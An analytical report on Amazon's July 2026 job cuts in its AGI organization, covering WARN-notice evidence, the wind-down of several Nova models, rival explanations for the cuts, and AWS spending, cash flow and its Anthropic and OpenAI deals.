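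But the act covers only large cuts, and it counts them site by site. An employer that closes a site, or a distinct unit within one, must give notice if at least 50 people lose their jobs within 30 days. If the site stays open, the threshold is 500 people, or 50 if they make up at least a third of the staff there. Amazon could therefore cut 499 jobs in an office of 3,000 without giving notice under the federal act. Splitting a larger cut into batches would not by itself avoid the requirement, because batches at one site within 90 days generally count together.

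California has a stricter law. It covers any site that has had at least 75 employees in the past 12 months. The employer must give notice of a layoff of 50 or more people there, whatever their share of the staff, and of the site's closing, however few people still work there.

The San Francisco lab is a borderline case under both laws. It had about 80 people at its peak, and more than a dozen left, so fewer than 70 remained if Amazon did not replace them. If 65 were there in July and 20 of them found other jobs at Amazon, 45 would lose their jobs, too few for the federal act. California's law would still apply if the site had employed 75 people at any time since July 2025, but GeekWire's account of The Information's peak figure gives no date for it. The answer also depends on whether the lab counts as its own site or as part of a larger Amazon office.

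US WARN layoff notices, a compilation of state filings, had no notice from Amazon in California for July or August 2026. That is weak evidence that Amazon didn't file one, because the compilation is missing at least one earlier Amazon notice. Layoff Alert's *Amazon (SFO28) Layoffs* lists that notice, which covered 71 employees at an Amazon office on Market Street in San Francisco who were to leave in January 2026. The state's official list, California EDD's *WARN Report for 7/1/25 to 6/30/26*, doesn't settle the question either, because it ends three weeks before the cuts.

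Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters, is more informative. These are Amazon's main layoff notices there from October 2025 to August 2026, according to US WARN layoff notices:

| Date of notice | Jobs | Effective date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 2,303 | 26 January 2026 | 90 |
| 13 December 2025 | 84 | 2 February 2026 | 51 |
| 30 January 2026 | 2,198 | 28 April 2026 | 88 |
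| 2 July 2026 | 57 | 3 August 2026 | 32 |
| 31 August 2026 | 121 | 1 October 2026 | 31 |

Amazon filed the notice of 2 July nearly three weeks before the AGI cuts, and the jobs in it were to end on 3 August, too early for AGI staff, who had been promised 90 days of pay. The notice of 31 August is the only one that could plausibly include them. Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington*, reported that 49 of the 121 people worked in a single building in Bellevue, including a vice president of legal and applied scientists, a title Amazon often gives to machine learning researchers. The rest worked at other sites, some of them in warehouse jobs. The notice covered 12 sites in all, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon laying off 121 Washington employees in Seattle, Bellevue, and Sumner* (2026). Neither article connected the notice with the AGI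 organization.

The dates give some evidence both for and against the August notice including people cut on 22 July. In the two big rounds, the jobs ended about 90 days after the notice, which matches the 90 days of pay. If all 121 people in the August notice were to leave on 1 October after 90 days of pay, Amazon must have told them around 3 July, before the AGI cuts. However, Amazon filed both of its summer notices only about a month before the effective date, and the law requires 60 days, so it had presumably told at least some of these people before it filed. The smaller notices may well combine cuts from several weeks and give the date the first person leaves. In that case, the August notice could include people who were told on 22 July and were due to leave on 20 October.

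The filings suggest a rough upper limit on the AGI jobs lost in Washington. If the August notice includes AGI staff, it covers fewer than 121 of them. If it doesn't, the state probably lost fewer than 50 AGI jobs, because Amazon evidently files notices there even when no single building loses 50 people. A later notice of about 95 jobs doesn't change this estimate, because *Filing* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said they were part of cuts Amazon had already announced in its retail business.

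This evidence is consistent with a US total of several dozen to a few hundred job cuts, though gaps in the California record make the upper end uncertain. The filings don't show how many jobs were cut abroad, where technology companies often place data labelling, the kind of work Shanaa's team probably did.

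## The end of work on most Nova models and the rival explanations

On 28 July 2026, six days after Amazon confirmed the job cuts, Business Insider reported that the company was winding down most of its flagship Nova models. Its unnamed sources listed four: Premier, the large model from April 2025; Nova 2 Omni, which produces text and images; Canvas, which makes images; and Reel, which makes video clips. Amazon was moving their resources to Pieter Abbeel's Frontier Model Research (FMR) team, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs*.

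FMR was building one new flagship model, which Business Insider expected at re:Invent in December. The model might still carry the Nova name, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*. Amazon did not confirm the date or give any details of the model.

Omni's inclusion on the list was surprising because Amazon had presented it at re:Invent less than eight months earlier. 李 recounts in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型* that employees also told Business Insider that Amazon had published almost nothing about its plans for Nova and that people inside the company were unsure where the products were going.

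Almost all the coverage of the wind-down comes from that one article. *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure* (Wilkins, 2026) credits the story to Bloomberg, but its link leads to Business Insider, so Bloomberg does not appear to be a second source. But AWS publishes the dates on which it retires models, and these provide independent evidence for three of the four.

Amazon kept supporting Nova 2 Lite, its cheaper reasoning model; Nova 2 Sonic, its voice model; Nova Forge, its customization service; and Nova Act, its browser agent. It also improved at least the voice model, and was offering the new version, Nova 2.5 Sonic, by October.

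Nova 2 Pro, the strongest text model of December 2025, was in neither group. It is also missing from Amazon's list of Nova models. In that list, updated on 22 October, Amazon calls Nova Pro, which dates from December 2024, its most capable multimodal model.

### What the change meant for customers

Employees said the four models were in "keep the lights on" status, or KTLO. Engineers use the term for software that a company keeps running for existing customers but no longer prioritizes developing.

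Suppose the retailer from the refund example uses Premier for difficult disputes and Canvas for catalogue pictures. Both keep working in KTLO status, and Amazon presumably still repairs faults. But if Premier often misreads disputes over partial deliveries, the retailer can't expect a new version to fix that.

KTLO is an internal label and sets no end date. AWS's *Model lifecycle* describes a separate public process for retiring models. A model on Bedrock starts as Active, then spends at least six months as Legacy before it reaches End-of-Life, when requests to it fail. AWS set end dates of 14 September 2026 for Premier and 30 September for Canvas and Reel. Omni had no end date when eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) compared the KTLO and retirement lists, so its KTLO status did not mean that Amazon had decided to shut it down.

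A Legacy model is already less useful than an Active one. New customers cannot start using it, and existing customers cannot fine-tune it again or reserve new capacity. If the retailer had fine-tuned such a model on last year's returns policy, it could keep using that version but could not train it on this year's policy. Existing customers may also lose access after 15 days without use, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. A shop that uses Canvas once a month to make its catalogue pictures could lose access well before September.

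AWS does not move customers to another model automatically, so they have to change their own code. Changing the model's name is easy, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. For example, a careful retailer would run several hundred old disputes through the new model and check its decisions before letting it issue refunds. eWeek advised customers to compare quality, speed, security and cost, and to finish testing before the deadlines instead of waiting for an unconfirmed new model.

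Amazon responded that it changes its models "based on what customers need" and always gives customers "clear guidance and migration paths". It said it generally supports models for long periods, was still investing in Nova, and was as committed as ever to building advanced models. It did not dispute the list of four models or explain why customers no longer needed them.

Premier's users could move to the newer and much cheaper Nova 2 Lite. Amazon's October list contains no model that produces images or video, so users of Canvas and Reel had to switch to another company's model, on Bedrock or elsewhere. By November AWS listed both models as ended.

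Part of the wind-down began before the July news. AWS moved Premier to Legacy on 13 March and Canvas and Reel on 30 March, about four months before Business Insider's report. At the time, this could have been routine. AWS says developers usually retire a model once newer versions are available, and even good models don't stay current for long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, became Legacy that October, sooner after its release than Premier did.

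But Anthropic had a newer Opus to offer by then. Amazon had Omni, which raters strongly preferred to Canvas, but Omni then lost its development priority too. After that, the retirement of Canvas no longer looked like an ordinary replacement, because Amazon was leaving image generation, at least for a time.

### Retreat

Journalists and Amazon offered three explanations for the July cuts. One was that Amazon was giving up on frontier models and would sell other companies' models instead. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab, and quit a race it never led* argued this when the San Francisco lab closed, saying that Amazon's own models had made little impression, that its real strategy was to sell infrastructure and agents through AWS, and that its big bet on models was its investment in Anthropic.

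The argument also depends on the premise that catching up would cost Amazon more than it would bring in. This is the most important premise, but there is little public evidence for it because Amazon does not publish what it spends on its models or earns from them.

There is better evidence that Amazon was behind. In December 2025 it had no flagship directly comparable to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, according to Axios' *AWS makes its AI power play in Vegas* (2025). The heads of the AGI organization and its San Francisco lab then left. In *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, Constantin (2026) called the subsequent wind-down "product-level proof of a retreat". By October the most capable multimodal model on Amazon's list was almost two years old, so whatever its intentions, Amazon was not selling a frontier model of its own that autumn.

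That gap would also appear if Amazon had stopped improving its old models to build a better one, which is what Business Insider's sources described. Constantin's article presents the wind-down as a retreat, but also reports that Amazon was putting its remaining effort into "one genuinely competitive foundation model". Wilkins, who wrote of "sustained failure", also reported that Amazon was diverting labor and computing power to a single frontier model. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* drew the more natural conclusion from the same facts, that Amazon "isn't exiting the AI race".

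The cuts are also odd for a company that is giving up. Ending the training of base models would save a great deal of computing power, but Amazon kept the team that trains them and closed a much smaller project, the San Francisco lab.

People who think Amazon is retreating could answer that large companies seldom give up all at once. Amazon might keep a model team because it had already assigned the chips, or because having its own model would help in negotiations with Anthropic. Either is possible, but nobody has produced evidence for it. Without that evidence, outsiders can't distinguish a slow retreat from an attempt to compete that may fail.

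Some of the disagreement is only about wording. Amazon did retreat from image and video generation, but that does not mean it gave up on the best text and coding models, which matter far more to AWS.

### Concentration

Amazon said it was focusing its efforts. Business Insider's sources said, more specifically, that Amazon cut side projects to put people and computing power into one competitive model. 李 reported that Peter DeSantis, the head of the AGI organization, favored a few strong models over separate lines for text, images and video.

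This explanation assumes that computing power is scarce even at Amazon, and that concentrating it on one model achieves more than dividing it among several. Suppose training a frontier model would take one chip a million days. With 10,000 chips, the training takes 100 days. If Amazon divides those chips equally among five models, each gets 2,000 and takes 500 days to train. By then rivals would probably have released several better models.

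The real gain was surely smaller than fivefold. Image and video models may need fewer chips than a flagship text model, and Amazon still had to run the old models for its customers. An expert in video generation may not be much help with a coding model.

The assumption about Amazon's motive is easier to defend. Technology analyst Jack Gold, quoted in *Amazon overhauls AI strategy, phasing out select Nova models*, thought Amazon mainly wanted to protect its cloud business from Google, which offers both a cloud and a good model of its own. As more companies use Gemini, Google's cloud earns more, potentially at AWS's expense. The growth figures Axios gave in December 2025 fit this worry. In the latest quarter, AWS had grown 20%, Google Cloud 34% and Microsoft's Azure 40%. But AWS was larger than either, and fast growth is harder for a larger business. Microsoft also relied heavily on OpenAI's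 models, so a cloud company can grow without building its own flagship model.

The timing, more than the statements, suggests that Amazon is concentrating its work on frontier models rather than abandoning them. Amazon put Abbeel in charge of frontier model research in December 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership*) and began retiring Premier, Canvas and Reel in March 2026. In June, DeSantis said he hoped to close the gap with the leading models within a year. The July cuts look like a later step in the same plan. Managers about to abandon frontier models would have had little reason to set a public deadline for catching up.

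The statements themselves are weaker evidence. Any company would prefer to describe its layoffs as an effort to focus. Business Insider's sources may have learned the reasons for the change from their managers. If so, their account is not independent of Amazon's.

The hardest fact to explain is that Amazon laid off people whose skills the new model would need. For example, the FMR project depended on post-training, and some of the layoffs were in post-training. If Amazon wanted to concentrate its staff on one model, it could have transferred them.

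Amazon may have transferred many of them without public notice, since only those who lost their jobs had reason to post about it. It may also have wanted a small team with plenty of computing power for each researcher, as Abbeel and David Luan had wanted for the San Francisco lab. On that view, chips were scarcer than people, and Amazon could end a project to free up chips without needing all of the project's staff elsewhere. This answer is plausible, but it narrows the explanation, because Amazon would have been concentrating its computing power and only some of its people.

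Even if Amazon made the cuts to concentrate on one project, the plan could still be a bad one. Gold thought Amazon could probably build a competitive model but asked "at what cost and how long to do so?" With one project instead of five, a failed training run or a poor design choice would leave Amazon with no new top-end model to sell.

### Deployment

GeekWire discussed the cuts alongside technology companies' efforts to make sure their enormous spending on AI produced tools businesses actually use. If many models are already good enough, businesses may find it harder to connect a model to their data and change their procedures than to find a better model. Amazon would then benefit from spending less on building models and more on helping customers use them.

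The main evidence is a new AWS organization called Forward Deployed Engineering, which Amazon announced on 30 June, three weeks before the cuts. AWS committed an initial $1 billion to it, according to *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers* (Bensinger, 2026). *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that the money is for scaling up engineering teams, market development, cash and credits, and payments to partner companies.

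According to Quartz (2026), a pod of about five or six engineers works inside a customer's company for roughly 45 days. At the retailer, the pod might connect the refund agent to the order database and the payment system, agree with the security staff on what the agent may do, and put it to work on real requests. The retailer's engineers would watch at first, then build alongside the pod, and finally run the agent themselves. AWS charges a fixed price based on results instead of billing by the hour.

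The first customers included the National Football League, Southwest Airlines and Cox Automotive. The league said it had launched products for fans within weeks, though Amazon chose that example for its own announcement.

AWS said the workforce numbered in the thousands. If 2,000 engineers worked in pods of six on back-to-back projects, they could complete about 2,700 projects a year. The agents they leave behind run in the customers' own AWS environments, so AWS keeps earning from them, whichever company built the model.

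AWS planned to fill some of the jobs by moving people from elsewhere in Amazon. This is the closest link to the AGI cuts, but it is weak because Amazon did not say that any of these people came from the AGI organization, which is separate from the new AWS unit. Amazon had announced the jobs three weeks before the cuts, so it could have moved its model builders into customer work directly if it had wanted to. Instead, it offered the people it laid off the chance to look for other roles.

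Nothing in Amazon's announcement suggests that the $1 billion for the new unit came out of the AGI organization's budget, and Amazon could afford to fund both. AWS had also been doing this kind of work the whole time the AGI organization was building its Nova models. Its Generative AI Innovation Center had worked on thousands of customer projects in the three years before the announcement. The new unit shows that Amazon considered deployment important, but not that it cut jobs in AGI for that reason.

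### What each explanation implied for the rest of 2026

Deployment is compatible with either of the other explanations. Amazon could build one strong model and send engineers to help customers use it, or it could stop building frontier models and send the engineers to install Claude.

Retreat and concentration conflict, at least over frontier models, because Amazon could not both give up on them and put its best people and chips into one. But it could try once more and give up if the new model disappointed. It could also concentrate on text and coding and leave images and video to others, which is in effect what Business Insider described.

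The explanations led to different expectations for the months after July:

| By the end of 2026 | If Amazon was retreating | If it was concentrating | If it was shifting to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship model | None, or a minor one | One, much better than Nova 2 Pro | Either |
| Abbeel's team | Loses people and chips | Gains people and chips | Either |
| Amazon's own image and video models | None | None, or only as part of the flagship | Either |
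| Embedded engineers at AWS | Either | Either | More of them, some from the AGI organization |

The absence of new image and video models would therefore not help show whether Amazon was retreating or concentrating its efforts, but the release of a new flagship model would. Suppose, for illustration, that Amazon had an 80% chance of releasing one by the end of the year if it was concentrating and a 20% chance if it was retreating. A release would then multiply the odds in favor of concentration by four, so someone who began at even odds would end up 80% confident in that explanation.

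Growth in the embedded-engineer program would be much weaker evidence about the cuts. AWS had already announced the program and its funding, so it was likely to grow whatever the reason for the layoffs. If the chance of growth was 95% with a shift away from model building and 90% without one, growth would multiply the odds of a shift by only about 1.06. Staff transfers from the AGI organization would be far more informative, but outsiders might never learn of them.

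A missing model at re:Invent in December would also have been hard to interpret, because Amazon never promised one there and large models are often late. DeSantis had given himself until about June 2027, so a missing model would have weakened the concentration explanation without refuting it.

A new model's quality would matter as well as its existence. A weak flagship could come from a company that had lost interest or from one that had tried hard and failed. Coding performance was the best way to distinguish the two, because Nova 2 Pro had trailed its rivals in coding and a serious attempt to catch up would have had to start there.

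## Why Amazon cut jobs while spending more on AI

### The results of 30 July 2026

Eight days after confirming the AGI cuts, Amazon published strong second-quarter results. AWS sales had grown 37% in a year, to $42.2 billion (Amazon, 2026). Wall Street had expected about 33%, according to *Amazon’s AWS Earnings Preview* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon's operating income, the profit from running the business, rose 43% to $27.5 billion, and AWS earned three fifths of it.

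Net income was much higher, at $62.6 billion, but most of it came from a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly on Amazon's investments in Anthropic. The gain brought in no cash, so Amazon subtracts it from net income in its cash flow statement.

The cash figures were much weaker. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. Over the 12 months to June 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $161.4 billion and it spent $169.0 billion, so its free cash flow was −$7.6 billion. A year earlier it had been $18.2 billion.

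Jassy nevertheless told investors that day that he had raised his forecast for Amazon's 2026 capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) from $200 billion to $220 billion. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) attributed the increase to the higher cost of memory. Jassy also said that Amazon would be short of computing capacity in 2026 and 2027. Amazon's share price rose more than 9% in after-hours trading.

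Amazon laid off people who build AI models and, within about a week, added $20 billion to a budget that goes mostly to AI. The longer history of Amazon's layoffs and spending makes it unlikely that the AGI unit's staff lost their jobs to pay for chips, though this is harder to rule out for layoffs across the company as a whole.

### The layoffs from October 2025 to December 2026

Jassy had already told employees, in a message that Amazon published on 17 June 2025, that because of AI the company would need "fewer people doing some of the jobs that are being done today" and more people doing other kinds of work. He wasn't sure how the two would balance, but he expected the corporate workforce to shrink over the next few years as AI made the company more efficient.

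Four months later, in October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, followed by another 16,000 in January 2026. Together they were the largest layoffs in its history, as IT Home's *亚马逊零售部门裁员数百人* (2026) noted, and affected almost 9% of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees. Smaller rounds followed, including one in robotics and the one in the AGI organization.

| Date | Jobs cut | Where | Amazon's main stated reason |
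|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | About 14,000 | Corporate staff across the company | Fewer layers of management |
| 28 January 2026 | About 16,000 | Corporate staff across the company | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy |
| 22 July 2026 | Undisclosed | AGI organization | Focus on what matters most to customers |
| Early October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly retail | Better team structure |
| 1 December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly retail and human resources | Better team structure |

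Amazon's total workforce grew from 1,578,000 employees at the end of September 2025 to 1,595,000 at the end of June 2026, not counting contractors and temporary staff. Most of these employees work in warehouses and delivery, so the company can cut tens of thousands of office jobs and still grow. Total headcount is therefore of little use for judging how AI is affecting office work at Amazon.

Amazon's executives explained the October 2025 cuts differently. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, wrote in the announcement that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, and that Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up. A headline in the trade magazine CRN, linked in its *Amazon Q3 Results*, gave AI innovation as the reason. According to Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*, Jassy told investors two days after the announcement that the cuts were meant to improve Amazon's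 culture and efficiency and were not a result of AI, "not right now at least".

These statements are compatible. Galetti argued that competition in AI rewards companies that decide quickly, and a company might remove managers to speed up decisions even if no software could do their work. Jassy denied that software had already taken over the jobs. His June 2025 message was a forecast for the next few years, so it doesn't show that AI caused a cut four months later.

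Executives also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. Crediting AI may impress investors who want a return on the spending, while denying its role avoids alarming the remaining staff, whom executives are asking to use AI every day. Jassy's denial has some credibility because he made it to investors, who might well have preferred to hear the opposite.

In October 2026 the cuts moved to retail. They affected workers in customer service, marketplace seller support and engineering in the US, India and the UK, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact unclear* (2026). A source told Reuters that fewer than 1,000 white-collar workers lost their jobs (*Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division*, 2026).

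Amazon made the December cuts in the same week as re:Invent. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) reports that the cuts affected staff in Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources. Reuters again reported fewer than 1,000 cuts, while GeekWire reported a few hundred, according to *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (EconoTimes, 2026). About 300 of the jobs were in the stores team, according to *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026).

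Amazon spokesman Brad Glasser told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that the company had changed some teams because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities" (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026). His statement does not mention AI. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) reports that Amazon denies that AI is behind its cuts and instead blames bureaucracy left over from its pandemic hiring boom.

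The article is weak evidence of what Amazon said in December, because it quotes nobody making the denial and seems to confuse the new cuts with 95 earlier ones in Washington state. But Jassy took the same position in October 2025, so Amazon has probably held to it.

The denial is most doubtful for customer service. AWS tells its customers to give work like answering refund requests to AI agents, and Amazon, which has one of the largest customer service operations in the world, has probably done some of this itself. No one has published figures showing how many of the jobs cut in October involved this kind of work.

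### Where the $220 billion goes

Jassy announced the original plan in February 2026, with Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2025. The company expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026, and he named AI, chips, robotics and satellites as the opportunities. Amazon had spent $128 billion in 2025, so $220 billion in 2026 would be a 72% increase.

Most of the money pays for AI data centers, and some goes to robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The $220 billion is therefore not all for AI, though Amazon does not publish an exact breakdown. Most of the AI spending builds computing capacity that AWS rents to others rather than supporting Amazon's own models.

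The extra $20 billion is also less of an expansion than it looks. If higher memory prices account for all of it, Amazon is paying more for the same number of machines.

The quarterly results show how fast the spending overtook the cash coming in. The table's three cash columns give totals, in billions of dollars, for the 12 months ending with each quarter. The third-quarter figure for property and equipment is calculated from the cash from operations and free cash flow in Amazon (2026).

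| Quarter | AWS sales growth | Cash from operations | Property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 20% | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 24% | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 28% | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 37% | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 39% | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Amazon's cash from operations grew by about $38 billion in a year, while its purchases grew by about $95 billion. Amazon borrowed to cover part of the difference. Its long-term debt almost doubled in six months, from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $128.9 billion at the end of June.

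Amazon did not raise its 2026 spending estimate again in October. It spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. That brought its total for the first nine months to about $172 billion, which leaves only about $48 billion for the last quarter if the estimate is right. Jassy expected a significant increase in 2027 and said Amazon could afford it, according to Wallstreetcn's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026).

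Investors were less comfortable with this than they had been in July. The shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, although AWS had just grown at its fastest rate in nearly five years and Amazon had reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%. D'Innocenzio wrote that investors were worried about how quickly Amazon was using up its cash.

Still, customers were using the new capacity about as quickly as Amazon installed it. Jassy said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, and he forecast that AWS would grow by 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon was spending ahead of its income, but it had orders for much of what it was building. The value of contracts AWS had signed but not yet fulfilled rose from $496 billion in June to $578 billion in September.

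### The deals with Anthropic and OpenAI

Many of those orders come from two AI developers in which Amazon has also invested. It is easy to get different totals for these deals, because the companies announced them in stages and part of the money depends on conditions. These are the amounts in the companies' own announcements:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment agreed before 2026 | $8 billion | None |
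| Investment announced in 2026 | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion later | $15 billion, and $35 billion if certain conditions are met |
| Commitment to buy from AWS | More than $100 billion over ten years | $38 billion over seven years, and another $100 billion over eight |

Amazon's investment in OpenAI is $15 billion, or $50 billion including the conditional part. Its investment in Anthropic could be anywhere from $13 billion to $33 billion. Amazon and Anthropic announced Anthropic's ten-year commitment in April 2026, so it is probably the agreement for at least $110 billion in Anthropic's stock market filing.

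Free cash flow does not include these investments. Amazon reports them in a separate line of its cash flow statement, together with acquisitions and some other items. That line came to $15.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is consistent with the first payment to OpenAI, and $24.4 billion in the second quarter. Amazon therefore needed considerably more cash in the first half of the year than its negative free cash flow suggests.

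Some of the money Amazon invests in OpenAI and Anthropic comes back, because both companies need enormous amounts of computing power and can use the investment to buy it from Amazon. Spread evenly over the years, the commitments in the table would bring AWS about $28 billion a year, or 15% of its annual sales rate in October. If either company ran into trouble, Amazon could lose a major customer and much of its investment at the same time.

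Both developers also agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon described their commitments as running for several years and covering several gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The deals made Amazon's own model builders less essential. By July 2026 Amazon could sell Claude and OpenAI's models, earn money from the chips that ran them, and learn from two leading developers what its next chips needed. Its paper profit on Anthropic in one quarter was also several hundred times what an 80-person research team would cost in a year.

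### Three ways AI can cost someone a job

"Laid off because of AI" can mean different things. Suppose the retailer that wants a model to answer refund requests now employs ten people to answer them. In the simplest case, called replacement, a software agent takes over the requests and the retailer lays off eight of the ten.

In a squeeze, the retailer spends so much on the AI agent that it has to save elsewhere, so it lays off two people in marketing even though no software does their work.

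In redirection, a company cuts jobs because its plans for AI have changed. Suppose the retailer has three developers building its own refund model, then decides to rent a model from AWS instead. It no longer needs people who can train a model, so it lays off the three developers, though it may hire one person to check an agent's decisions. It might have made the same change even if money were no problem.

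All three can occur in the same layoff, but they leave different evidence. After a replacement, the work continues without the people who did it. In a squeeze, the savings have to be large enough to matter, and managers are likely to look for them wherever staff are expensive and easy to spare. In a redirection, the company cuts particular skills and projects while keeping or hiring people with other skills.

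### Replacement in the AGI organization

AI could plausibly have replaced workers in data services. Models can now write some of the training data that people used to write and grade replies that human raters used to compare. If Amazon's models had become good enough at this, the team under Adeeb Shanaa might have needed far fewer people. AI could also have made post-training staff more productive, since much of their work is writing and testing code.

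But most of the known July cuts ended the work as well as the jobs. Amazon closed the San Francisco lab. It gave four models a low priority and had completely shut down three of them by the autumn. Nobody was developing Canvas any more, so there was no development work for an agent to take over.

Nova Forge and Nova Act are possible exceptions, since Amazon kept offering both while laying off some of the people who worked on customization and agents. Software might have taken over some of that work, but the remaining employees might also have done more, or Amazon might have improved the services more slowly. In their posts and statements, neither the employees nor Amazon mentioned replacement, and an employee replaced by a model would have had good reason to.

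### The squeeze, in numbers

The idea that AI spending put pressure on Amazon to cut jobs is the easiest to test, because it depends on how the savings from the cuts compare with the spending. Amazon doesn't publish how many AGI jobs it cut or how much those employees cost, so the calculation needs assumptions.

We assume that Amazon laid off 80 researchers, about as many people as the San Francisco lab had at its peak, and that each cost $1 million a year in salary, shares and benefits. For the company-wide cuts, we assume an average cost of $300,000 per person. The real averages could easily be half or twice these guesses. The last column compares the savings with the original $200 billion spending plan.

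| Assumed cut | Assumed yearly cost per person | Yearly saving | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 researchers | $1 million | $80 million | 0.04% |
| 300 AGI employees | $1 million | $300 million | 0.15% |
| 16,000 corporate employees | $300,000 | $4.8 billion | 2.4% |
| 30,000 corporate employees | $300,000 | $9 billion | 4.5% |

Amazon is spending $220 billion a year, or $80 million about every three hours. Rising memory costs alone added 250 times that $80 million to its budget. The first year's saving would be less than $80 million because Amazon promised US employees 90 days of pay and offered severance after that.

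Cutting 80 jobs would save 1% of $200 billion only if each employee cost $25 million a year. A few famous AI researchers may earn that much, but not everyone in a lab does. Amazon's need for money to build data centers therefore cannot explain why it cut the AGI jobs.

The saving from the company-wide cuts is small compared with capital expenditure, at 4.5%, but larger compared with the amount that expenditure takes off each year's profit. When Amazon buys a chip, it does not subtract the whole price from that year's profit. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, as depreciation. Wages mostly reduce profit straight away. If the $200 billion of assets lasted five years on average, they would reduce profit by $40 billion a year, and $9 billion of wages would be more than a fifth of that.

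Amazon's results support the same point without an assumption about how long the assets last. Depreciation and similar costs were $4.8 billion higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. Laying off 30,000 people who each cost $300,000 a year would save about $2.3 billion a quarter, offsetting nearly half of that increase. The same saving would equal 1.1% of third-quarter sales. Without it, the record operating margin of 13.9% would have been about 12.8%.

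Saving this much would require that all 30,000 people left and that Amazon did not replace them. Some surely found other jobs in the company. Still, Amazon's accounts suggest that it was economizing on office staff. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the cost of the shares it gives employees fell by 8% and general and administrative costs fell by 6%. Spending on technology and infrastructure, which includes the pay of many engineers and much of the cost of data centers, rose by 22%.

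The comparison with free cash flow also supports the squeeze explanation, at least for a time. A saving of $9 billion a year would more than cover the $7.6 billion shortfall that Amazon reported in July. By October the shortfall was $42.4 billion, and the same saving would have covered only about a fifth of it.

But Amazon was also making more profit than ever and could borrow easily, and Jassy told investors in October 2025 that the first large cut was not really about money. A company in this position can build data centers without laying anyone off. It may still choose layoffs because investors who see cash running out like to see costs falling. Someone could fairly call that a squeeze, though it comes from managers' wish to look disciplined rather than from a lack of money.

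That weaker kind of pressure could also have reached the AGI organization. If Jassy had asked every executive to reduce staff by some percentage, Peter DeSantis would have had to cut jobs even if those jobs cost little. The arithmetic does not rule this out. But there is no report of such a target for the AGI organization, and closing a whole site while keeping the base-model team does not look like an equal cut for everyone.

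### Redirection, and the price of a chip

Redirection best fits the July cuts. Amazon dropped image and video models, closed a lab with a long-term research agenda, and kept Pieter Abbeel's team, whose members are probably among the highest-paid in the organization. If managers had mainly wanted to save on wages, they would have had a strong reason to cut that team too. Amazon was also spending $1 billion to put engineers inside its customers' companies, so it was willing to pay for the skills it wanted.

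Redirection also suggests a better link between the spending and the layoffs. Jassy said that Amazon did not have enough capacity for its customers, so every chip used to train Amazon's own models is one that AWS cannot rent to them. If the models Amazon stopped developing had occupied 10,000 chips, and AWS could rent each for $2 an hour, the lost income would be about $175 million a year, more than twice the assumed pay of the 80 researchers.

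The number of chips and their price are invented for illustration, but for large models the conclusion does not depend much on them. A model team's computing power can easily cost more than its wages. When chips are scarce, ending a project saves most of its cost even if the company keeps all the staff, but leaves them with little to work with. Researchers who lose their chips are likely to be laid off or leave soon afterwards.

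This effect would be strongest for side projects. Business Insider's sources said resources from the four models went to Abbeel's team, so at least some of the chips probably stayed inside the AGI organization. Amazon might have rented out the rest, but outsiders cannot tell because it doesn't publish how much of its capacity it uses for its own models.

Amazon could have dropped the side projects either to concentrate on one strong model or as a first step out of the model business. Jassy made the second explanation more credible on 30 July. Gerut reported him saying that AWS could have "a wildly successful business" without a frontier model of its own, because no single model would rule the world.

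In October he went further and predicted that within two or three years there would be six to eight frontier models of similar quality, and that most companies would use several of them. If he is right, AWS earns money whichever model a customer picks, and another good model from Amazon would add fairly little. Customers would also have less reason to choose a cloud for one model, which was supposed to be Google's advantage.

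However, Jassy was answering investors who knew that Amazon's models were behind, so he had reason to reassure them that the company could do without a frontier model, whatever he was planning. His claim was also about what AWS needs, and companies often build things they don't need. An in-house model would let Amazon keep the whole payment from each customer and give it a fallback if Anthropic or OpenAI raised their prices or moved their business to another cloud.

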